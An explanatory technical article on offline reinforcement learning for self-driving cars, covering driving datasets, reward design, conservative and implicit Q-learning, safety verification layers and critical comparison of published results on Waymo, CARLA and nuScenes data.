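# Safe reinforcement learning from real driving data: offline learning, safety verification and adversarial robustness

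## Learning to drive from recordings, and what makes it unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards, usually by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting. A car cannot learn this way on public roads because its early mistakes would injure people. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) replaces trial and error with recorded data, and researchers have recorded hundreds of hours of ordinary traffic in fine detail. An algorithm learns a policy from a fixed dataset of such recordings. The policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to an action such as braking or steering.

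Recordings of real driving contain few crashes, so a policy learned from them can fail in situations the recordings don't cover. To guard against this, engineers add a verification layer that checks the policy's actions and blocks unsafe ones. They also use adversarial training, which exposes the policy to disturbed sensors or hostile traffic before it drives.

### Car following as a decision problem

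Take a car that follows another on a highway. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a problem in which each decision affects the next. The *state* consists of the follower's speed, the gap to the leader and the difference between their speeds. The *action* is an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s², chosen anew every tenth of a second. A *transition rule* gives the next state from the present state and action alone, here by elementary mechanics. The *reward* is a number that scores each step:

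r = F(time to collision) + F(headway) − jerk²/3600

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed. Its term is zero above 7 seconds and log(TTC/7) below that, so it falls from zero without limit as a crash approaches. The headway term rewards following about 1.3 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, the most common value among the recorded drivers. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, serves as a measure of discomfort.

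Suppose the follower drives at 20 m/s, the leader at 15 m/s, and the gap is 30 m. The time to collision is 6 seconds, which lowers the reward by 0.15, and the headway is 1.5 seconds, which raises it by 0.61. With steady acceleration, the total reward is about 0.45. At the same speeds but with a gap of 10 m, the reward drops to about −1.2.

A good policy maximizes the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Zhu and colleagues used a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, so a reward ten seconds ahead counts for 37% of an immediate one. The Q-value of an action is the estimated total of these discounted rewards if the car takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. It obeys a recursive equation, in which s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy takes there:

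Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Zhu and colleagues trained their policy by trial and error in a simple simulation with traffic from real recordings, so their work is not offline RL. Of the policy's minimum times to collision, 8% were below 5 seconds, compared with 35% for the human drivers in the data. The comparison favours the policy because its reward penalized short times to collision, but it still gives a reason to aim for more than copying human driving.

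### Copying the driver, and how errors compound

Behaviour cloning ignores rewards and uses supervised learning to copy the recorded driver's action in each state. For example, given the current gap and speeds, it predicts the acceleration the human chose. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025), which trains policies on recordings from the self-driving company Waymo, describes cloned policies as often effective at predicting one step ahead but brittle when they drive. If a policy brakes slightly late, it leaves a shorter gap than the human would have left. The recordings contain fewer examples of that situation, so the next error tends to be larger, and the car drifts further from anything in the data.

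Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard bound. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, its extra cost over H steps can grow as H²ε, compared with only Hε if errors had no effect on later states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the H² term informally. The first error occurs at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and a policy that cannot recover then errs on all H−t+1 remaining steps. For a nine-second drive with ten decisions a second and an error rate of one in a thousand, summing over t gives about 4 expected wrong steps, against 0.09 if every error stayed isolated.

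Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy drives, an expert labels the states it reaches with the correct action, and the algorithm retrains on the enlarged dataset. The total error then grows only linearly with H if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without additional assumptions, no algorithm can improve on quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert. Using DAgger on a real road also means letting a half-trained policy drive, which learning from recordings is meant to avoid.

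These bounds suit problems in which an action is either right or wrong, such as a move in chess. Acceleration and steering angle are continuous, so an imitator almost never matches them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with such actions the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the system damps out disturbances on its own and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In the proof, the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two possible systems it faces, and any smooth policy that imitates the expert well will destabilize one of them. The result covers every method that learns from expert data alone, including offline RL. In a simulation of such a system, a network trained by behavior cloning ended up further off course than random control inputs did.

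The bound does not apply to every policy. Simchowitz and colleagues found much smaller errors with diffusion policies, which sample actions from a learned distribution, and even smaller errors when the policy committed to several actions at a time. Plain cloning also avoids the exponential growth in error if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's path. These results concern worst-case constructions, not cars, and recordings of many different drivers presumably have more spread than those of a single expert. Still, a low error on recorded states is weak evidence that a policy will drive safely.

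### Learning from rewards without driving

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the problem in the form that later work uses. The algorithm receives a fixed set of transitions (s, a, s′, r), each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the state that followed and the reward. Without collecting more data, it must produce the policy that earns the largest total reward when deployed. To do better than the recorded drivers, the policy must act differently from them in some states, and the data do not show what would have happened if they had acted that way. Levine and colleagues call these "what if" questions the core difficulty.

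Ordinary Q-learning answers them badly. It fits a network to the equation above, taking a′ to be the action with the highest Q-value in s′. A recorded car always reached s′, but the search for a′ covers every acceleration, including those that no driver chose there. The network extrapolates the Q-values of those actions, sometimes too low and sometimes too high, and taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

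In the running example, suppose that every driver who came within 10 m of a slower leader braked. Full acceleration at that point would cause a collision, but no transition in the data contains that action. If the network gives it a Q-value of 12, while the correct value for braking is 5, the target for the preceding state is almost 7 too high. Most of that error carries over to the state before that, and the policy learns to accelerate. In online training, the car would accelerate and the resulting penalty would lower the estimate, but the offline data contain no transition that would correct it.

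Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows the effect on a simulated running robot. A standard algorithm trained offline first improved, then collapsed as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse, so it differs from ordinary overfitting. More varied actions in the data do help. If the data come from a driver who acts at random, no action is out-of-distribution (absent or nearly absent from the training data), and ordinary algorithms can do very well. Data from competent human drivers have much less variety, because nearly all of them brake when the gap to the car ahead is short.

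One family of remedies forces the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Another trains several Q-networks and penalises actions for which their estimates differ. A third, known as conservatism, deliberately lowers value estimates for actions that the data do not support; its best-known form is conservative Q-learning. However, a policy that stays close to mediocre drivers may be much worse than the best one the data could support. Levine and colleagues therefore see merit in a looser rule that excludes only actions outside the recorded range. Under this rule, the policy is allowed to brake every time as hard as only one driver in a hundred did.

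### What the recordings hold

Four public datasets recur in this research. The oldest is NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a US Department of Transportation programme. The Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) describes how eight cameras on a 36-storey building in Los Angeles filmed 640 m of freeway as morning congestion built up. Zhu and colleagues took the 1,341 car-following events they used from a second NGSIM site, on Interstate 80 near San Francisco.

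*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) presents recordings from a drone hovering beside German motorways, where drivers hardly notice it and no vehicle hides another. Cars with onboard sensors recorded the other two datasets. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) releases camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance by laser), with hand-drawn boxes around every object. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) presents the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which gives the tracks of all nearby road users along with maps and traffic-light states.

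| Dataset | Place and time | Amount | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, highway part | Two Californian freeways, 2005 | 1.5 hours, 9,206 vehicles | 10 |
| highD | Six sites near Cologne, 2017–2018 | 16.5 hours, about 110,000 vehicles | 25 |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 5.5 hours in 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds | 2 |
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities | 574 hours in about 104,000 segments of 20 seconds | 10 |

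How the recordings in a dataset were selected matters as much as how many there are. Ettinger and colleagues note that vehicles usually drive straight at constant speed, so they searched a much larger archive for merges, unprotected turns, close encounters and hard accelerations, and cut the results into 9.1-second scenes. Caesar and colleagues picked their thousand scenes by hand, preferring dense traffic, jaywalkers and other awkward situations. Both datasets therefore contain a higher share of difficult situations than ordinary driving does, and neither can be used to estimate how often those situations occur. highD includes all passing traffic, but it was recorded only by day, in sunshine and without wind, and the typical vehicle is in view for less than 14 seconds.

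Crashes are scarce in recorded driving data. *DriveReward* (2026), from Tsinghua University and the car maker Xiaomi, constructs examples of bad driving because conventional datasets contain too few failures. Some recorded collisions are also false. Krajewski and colleagues point out that the original NGSIM tracks sometimes put two cars driving side by side into the same lane, so that overtaking looks like a crash. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (2025) obtains its collisions by letting imperfect policies, one of them purely random, drive in a simulator built from real nuScenes scenes.

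### Adding rewards afterwards

Offline RL needs a reward for every transition, but driving datasets rarely include one. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025) identify this as the obstacle to using Waymo's data, nuScenes and Audi's A2D2 dataset. The usual solution is a formula that computes the reward from the recorded positions and speeds. *UMBRELLA* (2021), an early offline method tested on NGSIM, penalized closeness to lane markings and to other vehicles, the latter more heavily at higher speed. *DiDrive* (2026) gives −100 for a collision and small, steady rewards for normal driving. With such a heavy-tailed reward, a few rare events dominate the total, and a dataset without collisions never triggers the largest term.

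Asodia and colleagues compute rewards from camera images. A network labels every pixel as road, pedestrian, vehicle and so on. The method then adds up three risk factors: a pedestrian on or near the road, a zebra crossing partly hidden by traffic, and a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view. When the total passes a threshold, the reward switches from favouring speed to penalizing it, in proportion to the square of the speed divided by the distance to the pedestrian. In simulation, every offline algorithm they trained on these rewards produced a meaningful policy. On a sample of the Audi recordings, the computed rewards differed moderately from a human annotator's, and the method flagged some unsafe states that the annotator had missed. Without an accident on record, neither assessment can be confirmed when the two disagree.

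Other groups learn the reward. *DriveReward* trains a vision-language model to score driving, and policies tuned with it perform about as well as those tuned with rule-based rewards. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) labels the reward for a limited number of states and trains a model to predict it for the rest. Coarser labels take less effort to collect but are less informative. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), each drive has a single label for whether a safety violation occurred, so the algorithm has to infer which earlier decision led to the violation.

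### Two kinds of verification, two kinds of robustness

While the car drives, a verification layer tests each acceleration the policy proposes against a safety condition, and blocks or corrects any that fail. For a car following another, the condition might be that it could still stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as its tyres allow. To check this, the layer can compute a reachable set, which is all the states a vehicle could occupy within a given time under stated limits on its motion. Some layers, called shields, restrict the policy to actions judged safe under a model of the environment.

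Verification can also mean proving, before the car drives, what the neural network will output. For example, an analysis of the weights might prove that the network brakes whenever the gap is under 10 m and the closing speed is over 5 m/s. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do, but it doesn't show that braking will be enough, because that depends on how both cars move. A verification layer needs no access to the weights and can be used with any policy. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model and measurements, and the layer fails if no safe action remains by the time it intervenes.

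"Adversarial robustness" also has two meanings. The first is tolerance of observation perturbations, which are bounded errors in what the policy observes while traffic behaves as usual. For example, the sensor might report a gap of 12 m when the true gap is 10 m, so the policy brakes too gently. The second is tolerance of hostile road users when the sensors are accurate. The vehicle ahead might brake at the worst possible moment, or a car in the next lane might cut in. Adversarial training exists for both, and trains the policy against an opponent that searches for the most harmful perturbation or manoeuvre.

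Success against one opponent is no evidence of success against the other. Both opponents also need limits, because an unbounded sensor error can hide any obstacle, and a driver determined to ram the car will usually succeed. A result therefore means little unless we know what the opponent was allowed to do.

### Testing a learned policy

The easiest test to run compares the policy's actions with the human's in each recorded state. The policy's actions don't affect which state comes next, so this test cannot show errors compounding. A closed-loop test can, because each action changes the situation the policy faces next. The most common closed-loop test for recorded traffic is log replay, in which the tested car moves freely while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The simulation by Zhu and colleagues effectively worked this way, taking the leader's speed from the data. Replayed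 road users cannot react to the tested car, but this matters little in car following because a leader seldom reacts to the car behind.

Replayed traffic is less reliable for testing merges, because replayed cars cannot cooperate with the tested car. The Federal Highway Administration reports that drivers on crowded freeways often cooperate, and that traffic models without this cooperation predict too much congestion. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the replayed car behind may hit it, and the test counts a collision that a human driver would have avoided. Replay can also make merging look easier than it is, when a replayed driver leaves a gap that he had meant for someone else.

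Reactive simulation replaces the replayed cars with models that respond to the policy being tested. In the highway experiments of *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), trained models of human behaviour control the surrounding vehicles while the tested policy chooses whether to change speed or lane. The result depends on whether the models react as people would. They are likely to be least reliable just before a crash, because training examples of those moments are the scarcest.

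Road tests remove that doubt, but they put people at risk, and serious collisions are so rare per mile that a modest test distance proves little. Their results are also hard to compare with those from simulation, because simulation studies usually report the share of scenarios that end in a collision, while road tests report collisions per mile. There is no simple way to convert between the two when the scenarios were chosen for their difficulty.

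### Why the danger has to be inferred

The highD recordings do contain critical moments, which Krajewski and colleagues trace mainly to tailgating and risky lane changes. Suppose a driver follows half a second behind a truck and arrives safely. Under a reward that counts only speed and collisions, this drive is a success, and an offline algorithm that learned to tailgate from many such drives would have learned correctly from its data. The reward of Zhu and colleagues is lower for tailgating, but only because of its headway term, which is about 0.07 at half a second and 0.65 at the best headway. The time-to-collision term stays at zero as long as both vehicles hold the same speed, however small the gap. Both terms are based on ordinary driving and use no accident data. The headway curve follows the distribution of the recorded headways, and the 7-second limit is the 10th percentile of the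 recorded times to collision.

Every other way of filling the gap also has to get the missing information from somewhere. A physical model of braking can calculate the outcomes that the recordings lack, and a simulator can generate them by staging crashes. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) samples the rare critical moments in Waymo's data more often during training, but has to work out from the data itself which moments are critical. Levine and colleagues assume that the dataset covers the situations in which high rewards are possible, and add that no one knows a useful condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy. Driving data, however, is short of actions with disastrous outcomes, and more hours of careful driving add few of them.

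An action that is missing or rare in the data is not necessarily unsafe. Full acceleration towards a slower car is missing because it is dangerous. Emergency braking from high speed is nearly missing because drivers seldom need it, but when they do, it may be the only safe action. A method that penalizes rare actions treats the two alike unless it uses information other than how often each action occurs.

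## Conservative Q-learning on Waymo's recorded traffic

In August 2025, Antonio Guillen-Perez tested conservative Q-learning on recordings of real traffic in *From Imitation to Optimization*. The resulting policy collided in 4.1% of simulated scenes, compared with 31.1% for his best behaviour-cloning policy. Guillen-Perez is an independent researcher who used Waymo's public recordings and simulator, Waymax, although *DiDrive* attributes the study to Waymo.

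### From recordings to states, actions and rewards

Guillen-Perez used about 200,000 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The state at each step describes the scene from the car's point of view. It includes the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate, and the position, velocity, heading, size and type of the 15 nearest road users. It also includes nearby points on lane centrelines and crosswalks, the distance to any stop sign, the colour of the traffic light, and ten waypoints on the path ahead. All of these values are exact. Waymo built Waymax for research on driving behaviour without a perception system, so the tests leave out sensor errors.

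An action consists of an acceleration between −10 and 8 m/s² and a steering angle of up to 0.8 radians (46 degrees) to either side. This range is wider than normal driving requires. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) set the simulator's limit for feasible acceleration at 6 m/s² in *Waymax*, roughly the largest value they found in the recordings. The dataset contains positions but no pedal or steering-wheel movements. Guillen-Perez therefore ran the simulator's vehicle model backwards to find the action that would have moved the car from each recorded position to the next.

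The reward combines three terms:

r = tanh[(2 × route − 5 × danger − 3 × discomfort) / 10]

The route term rewards speed along the intended path and penalizes distance from it. The danger term is a penalty that grows quadratically once the time to collision with a vehicle ahead drops below 2.5 seconds. If the car drives at 20 m/s behind a leader at 15 m/s, the penalty starts when the gap falls below 12.5 m. With the 7-second threshold that Zhu and colleagues used, it would start at 35 m. Discomfort is the sum of squared acceleration and squared turning rate. The tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1 so that extreme penalties don't destabilize training.

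This reward has no term for a collision. The policy learns about danger only from short times to collision with a vehicle ahead, so a car approaching from the side adds no penalty. The discomfort term also discourages emergency braking. If acceleration enters in m/s², braking at 6 m/s² contributes −10.8 inside the tanh and brings the reward for that step down to almost −1, so continuing towards the obstacle could hardly score lower.

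Guillen-Perez used a discount factor of 0.95 per 0.1-second step, so a reward one second ahead counts for 60% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead for 8%. The policy's effective horizon is therefore a few seconds at most, which is long enough for braking behind a slower car but short for planning a merge.

### The penalty, term by term

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a small change to ordinary Q-learning. The Q-network still learns to satisfy the recursive equation for Q-values, but it also has to keep a penalty low. Training minimizes the average of the following expression over the dataset, where a_rec is the recorded action:

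α × [ln Σₐ e^Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)] + ½ × [Q(s, a_rec) − (r + γ Q(s′, a′))]²

The squared term is the ordinary error, which measures how far the Q-value of the recorded action is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

The first part is the penalty, whose logarithm runs over all possible actions and acts as a soft maximum, a smooth quantity slightly above the largest Q-value in the state. Reducing this soft maximum mainly lowers the Q-value of the action with the highest current estimate. Subtracting Q(s, a_rec) raises the value of the action the driver took. Levine and colleagues point out that without this subtraction, the penalty tends to make the value estimates too low. The weight α determines how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary error, and Guillen-Perez set it to 10.

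Consider a state with only three possible actions. The network gives braking a Q-value of 2 and keeping speed, which is the recorded action, a Q-value of 3. It gives a swerve that no driver ever made a Q-value of 5. Ordinary Q-learning would choose the swerve. The penalty, before multiplication by α, is

ln(e² + e³ + e⁵) − 3 = ln(175.9) − 3 ≈ 2.17

The penalty pushes each action's value down in proportion to that action's share of the sum inside the logarithm. It also pushes the recorded action's value up with a strength of 1. The table shows two training steps on the penalty alone, with a step size of 1.

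| Action | Q-value at the start | Share of the sum | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 2 | 4.2% | 1.96 | 1.90 |
| Keeping speed (recorded) | 3 | 11.4% | 3.89 | 4.48 |
| Swerving | 5 | 84.4% | 4.16 | 3.62 |

After two steps, keeping speed has the highest value. The penalty alone would widen the gap forever, but the squared error keeps the recorded action's Q-value near its target. No squared error limits how far the swerve's value falls, because the dataset has no transition that contains it. The recorded action's Q-value can still end up too high. With α at 10 and a share of 90%, the penalty pulls it upward with a force of 10 × 0.1, which the squared error balances when the Q-value is 1 above the target. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overestimate the values of actions common in the data.

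Acceleration and steering angle are continuous, so Guillen-Perez cannot sum over every possible action and instead estimates the sum from ten sampled actions per state. A second network, the policy, learns to output actions with high Q-values.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough and the policy changes slowly during training, the estimated value of the policy does not exceed its true value. This guarantee is about total reward, which in Guillen-Perez's work covers progress, comfort and the distance to the vehicle ahead, but not collisions directly. The guarantee is also limited to states in the dataset. Training never evaluates the Q-network in an unrecorded state, but Kumar and colleagues note that the policy may reach such states in use.

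The penalty also applies when a high estimate is correct. If the swerve really is worth 5 because something has fallen off the truck ahead, the calculation is the same and the policy learns to keep its speed.

### Results on 1,000 unseen scenes

Guillen-Perez compared the conservative policy with three policies trained by behavior cloning. The simplest takes the scene as one long list of numbers, and the second processes each type of object separately. The third uses a transformer, a network that can relate every object in the scene to every other. The conservative policy shares the third's transformer design and training data.

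| Policy | Success | Collision | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, flat list | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% | 8.9% |
| Cloning, separate objects | 11.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% |
| Cloning, transformer | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% | 18.9% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 53.2% |

The figures in the table are shares of the 1,000 scenes. They show that conservative Q-learning succeeded 3.1 times as often as the best cloned policy and collided 7.6 times less often, though the abstract gives these ratios as 3.2 and 7.4. The difference between 41 and 311 collisions is too large to be due to chance. Better networks nearly stopped the cloned policies from leaving the road but reduced their collisions by only about a third.

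Guillen-Perez credits the improvement to learning a conservative value function. However, the conservative policy also learned from a reward that marks short times to collision as bad, information the cloned policies lacked. None of the four policies was trained on the reward without the conservative penalty, so the table cannot separate the two effects.

### Unfinished runs, known routes and unspecified traffic

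At least 41.5% of the conservative policy's runs neither succeeded nor ended in a collision or off the road. For the transformer trained by cloning, the figure is at least 50.9%. Some of these cars may have driven too slowly or stopped, which would also make collisions less likely. A low collision rate should therefore be reported with a measure of progress. The only such measures in the table are success and goal completion, and Guillen-Perez defines neither. The conservative policy even succeeded slightly more often than it reached the goal.

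The ten waypoints in the state come from the path the recorded driver later took. If that driver steered around a parked van, the waypoints also lead around it. A real car's navigation system supplies the road to follow, but not this path. Both kinds of policy received the waypoints, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect, but the 4.1% is probably lower than it would be without the waypoints.

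Fu and colleagues gave their own policies a looser route consisting of all the paths along the road that the recorded car took. This reduced a cloned policy's collision rate only from 4.9% to 4.6%. They also found that a simulated car repeating the recorded human driving exactly "collides" in 0.6% to 0.7% of scenes because of noise in the recorded positions and sizes, which sets a floor for every other result. The conservative policy's rate is about six times that, even with the driver's path as input.

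How the other cars behaved matters more. Waymax offers log replay and reactive traffic. In reactive traffic, the intelligent driver model (IDM) sets each car's acceleration from the distance and relative speed of whatever is directly ahead. An IDM car stays on its recorded path but brakes when the tested car gets in its way. Guillen-Perez does not specify which option he used.

Fu and colleagues measured how much this choice can change a result. They trained two policies in Waymax by trial and error, one among replayed cars and the other among IDM cars. The policy trained among replayed cars collided in 8.7% of scenes with replayed traffic and 4.9% with IDM traffic. The policy trained among IDM cars collided in 25.2% and 6.5% respectively. Fu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit the other cars' tendency to stop. Compared with these results, a rate of 4.1% would be impressive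 in replayed traffic and unremarkable among IDM cars. IDM traffic is not realistic either, because IDM cars give way too readily. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), a more recent study on Waymo's recordings, avoids the ambiguity by testing its policy in both kinds of traffic.

The cloned policies also look weak next to those of Fu and colleagues, whose best one collided in 4.6% of scenes with IDM traffic. That is close to the rate of Guillen-Perez's conservative policy. If he used replayed traffic, his policies faced a harder test, and the figures are not directly comparable. Another likely reason for the gap is that Guillen-Perez trained his cloned policies to minimize the squared difference between their action and the recorded one. If half the drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the action with the smallest squared error is to steer straight at it.

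Fu and colleagues' best policy instead assigns a probability to each action in a fixed set, so it can choose one side. Their cloned policy with continuous actions could also represent several alternatives, but it collided in 11.2% of scenes. The conservative policy is less prone to averaging because it searches for a single action with a high Q-value. Part of its lead may come from this rather than from accounting for consequences.

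Guillen-Perez's follow-up, *Mining the Long Tail*, is the best evidence of how much the results depend on the details of the setup. He again trained a policy with conservative Q-learning on Waymo's data and tested it on 1,000 unseen scenes in Waymax. The policy collided in 16.0% of them and left the road in 29.5%, compared with 4.1% and 0.0% in the earlier study. He had changed the network, lowered α and replaced the time-to-collision penalty with one for being close to other road users. It is unknown which of these changes made the results worse. Sampling difficult moments more often during training reduced collisions to 5.5% at best, but the policy still left the road in 15.0% of scenes.

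The follow-up had a higher success rate than the first study, reaching 63.5% even without the special sampling. The shares for success, collision and leaving the road add up to 109%, so some runs must fall into more than one category. Together, the two studies suggest that a policy that learns from rewards can drive much better than one trained to copy actions by minimizing squared error, but that conservative Q-learning doesn't produce a low collision rate by itself.

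### Learning only from recorded actions

Conservative Q-learning evaluates unrecorded actions and then lowers their values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces a method that never evaluates them. It trains a second network, V(s), to estimate how good a state is when the car takes one of the better recorded actions. V is an expectile of the Q-values of the recorded actions, an average that gives more weight to high values as the parameter τ increases. It equals the ordinary mean when τ is 0.5 and approaches the largest of those Q-values as τ approaches 1.

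In the example above, suppose that half the drivers in similar states braked (Q-value 2) and half kept their speed (Q-value 3). With τ at 0.9, squared errors count nine times as much when the Q-value lies above V as when it lies below. V therefore satisfies 0.9 × (3 − V) = 0.1 × (V − 2), which gives V = 2.9. The swerve does not affect V, whatever value the network would give it. The Q-network then learns from r + γV(s′), with no search over possible actions.

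Kostrikov and colleagues obtain a policy by behaviour cloning, weighting each recorded action by e^(β(Q − V)) so that better actions count for more. With β at 1, keeping speed counts 2.7 times as much as braking. The policy can improve on the average driver by imitating the better decisions and by combining good parts of different drives. But it is not trained to attempt manoeuvres that no driver made, so, like the conservative policy, it has difficulty with rare emergencies.

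A simpler remedy, called TD3-BC, keeps the search for high Q-values but adds a cloning term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions.

### A diffusion policy in simulated towns

Many offline policies choose an action from a single bell curve, which suits situations with one good option. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into an action that resembles the recorded ones. It can learn that drivers go left or right around an obstacle but not straight ahead. However, the refinement can also produce an action unlike any in the data.

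*DiDrive*, published in September 2026, combines a diffusion policy with a preference for the better recorded actions. For each action in the dataset, the method estimates how much more often a good policy would take it than the recorded drivers did. These ratios steer the diffusion policy towards good actions without searching through unrecorded ones. While driving, the system generates 32 candidate actions and takes the one with the highest average score from 16 Q-networks. One additional module amplifies signs of nearby danger in the input, and another filters out irrelevant objects.

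The tests took place in CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns and computer-controlled traffic. All methods learned from the same 1.1 million steps of driving in one town. The table gives the results with 60 other vehicles, in that town and in one absent from the training data. Diffusion-QL is an earlier method that uses Q-values to guide a diffusion policy.

| Method | Success, familiar town | Success, new town | Average distance, new town |
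|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 33% | 58% | 264 m |
| TD3-BC | 72% | 35% | 251 m |
| Conservative Q-learning | 74% | 70% | 145 m |
| Diffusion-QL | 77% | 66% | 199 m |
| *DiDrive* | 85% | 81% | 283 m |

Each success rate comes from only 100 runs, so an eight-point lead could be due to chance. But *DiDrive* also leads in lighter traffic and in both towns. Most of its advantage comes from weighting the recorded actions. Removing the weighting lowered success in the familiar town from 85% to 44%, while removing both input modules lowered it only to 78%.

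Success here means that the car went 1,000 steps without colliding or leaving the road. It can succeed without reaching a destination, so the distance column is also important. In the new town, conservative Q-learning avoided failure more often than implicit Q-learning but covered little more than half the distance. The *DiDrive* study attributes this to excessive caution on unfamiliar roads. The same caution could explain many of the unfinished runs in Guillen-Perez's test, although he does not report how far those cars drove.

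*DiDrive* collided in 13% of its runs in dense traffic in the familiar town, and Guillen-Perez's policy collided in 4.1% of its runs. These rates don't show which policy is more dangerous, because the runs differ in length, traffic and roads. *DiDrive* outperformed conservative Q-learning in CARLA, but that does not establish that it would do so on Waymo's recordings. A fifth of *DiDrive*'s training data came from a policy that acted at random, and the dataset includes collisions, so the Q-networks could learn from actual examples how heavily crashes are penalized.

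## How the contents of a small dataset shape the policy

Researchers can safely collect bad driving in a simulator, so they can choose how much of it a training dataset contains. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, by Chihiro Noguchi and Takaki Yamamoto of Toyota, varies that amount. Its policy receives camera images and the car's own motion, but no list of nearby vehicles. The images come from a neural rendering of nuScenes, in which a network trained on the recorded footage generates views from positions the recording car never occupied.

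### Learning from imperfect drivers

Noguchi and Yamamoto let other policies drive through the nuScenes training scenes and recorded the results. They mostly used VAD, an existing policy that imitates human drivers, and added random noise to its planned path. They also used a later version, VADv2, and a policy that acted at random. Each drive ended with the scene, or earlier if the car crashed or left the road or its route. Each action was one of 4,096 short trajectories derived from human driving, so even the random policy made only humanlike movements.

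The reward is −10 for a crash or for leaving the road or route. A small additional penalty grows with the distance from what a human would have done.

Cloning the recorded action, as TD3-BC does, would here mean copying a noisy driver heading for a crash. Noguchi and Yamamoto therefore clone a "pseudo-expert". Their method finds the two points on the human's recorded path nearest to the simulated car and interpolates between the trajectories the human drove from those points. If the car is midway between a point from which the human covered 10 m in the next second and one from which he covered 8 m, the pseudo-expert covers 9 m. The method then clones whichever of the 4,096 trajectories is most similar to the pseudo-expert's.

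A weight α sets the strength of this cloning relative to the search for high Q-values. Without cloning, the policy collided in 87.3% of drives through hazardous scenes. The rate fell to 29.9% with α at 0.1 but rose to 48.8% with α at 1. It may have risen because the method matches the car's position but not the time. A human may have driven through a gap that has closed by the time a slower simulated car arrives.

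The table compares policies that share the VADv2 design. The ordinary scenes are 137 nuScenes scenes that were not used in training. The 20 hazardous scenes add a vehicle that approaches from the side or front, or blocks the lane. The collision rate is the share of test drives with a collision.

| Training | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, hazardous scenes |
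|---|---|---|---|
| Standard imitation | 73.0% | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Cloning the pseudo-expert, no rewards | 66.4% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Offline RL, cloning the recorded actions | 69.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Offline RL with pseudo-expert, noisy VAD data | 51.1% | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| Offline RL with pseudo-expert, VAD and random data | 35.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% |

The policy with the fewest collisions in hazardous scenes completed only 16% of its route in ordinary ones, so it avoided hazards largely by making little progress. Combining rewards with the pseudo-expert balanced safety and progress better than using either the pseudo-expert or standard imitation alone. All these policies are still far from usable, since even the lowest collision rate in ordinary scenes means 49 collisions in 137 drives. The task is harder than Guillen-Perez's because the policy must interpret images, and the collision count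 includes contact with barriers and road boundaries.

### Cautious and fast policies

Noguchi and Yamamoto trained 21 policies on different mixtures of data, keeping the algorithm and reward the same. The next table shows six of them, all with α at 0.2.

| Drivers in the training data | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, hazardous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
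| VAD, noise 0.1 | 59.6% | 36.7% | 30.6% |
| VAD, noise 0.2 | 58.4% | 40.7% | 45.0% |
| VAD, noise 0.4 | 38.7% | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Random policy | 45.3% | 67.0% | 74.2% |
| VAD, noise 0.2 and 0.4 in equal parts | 51.1% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| The same two plus random, 5:6:1 | 54.0% | 46.7% | 56.5% |

Monotonous data produced cautious policies, and more random data produced policies that covered more of the route but failed when they needed to stop. When a bus blocked the road, a policy trained on noisy VAD data stopped behind it, while one trained partly on random data tried to swerve around it and crashed.

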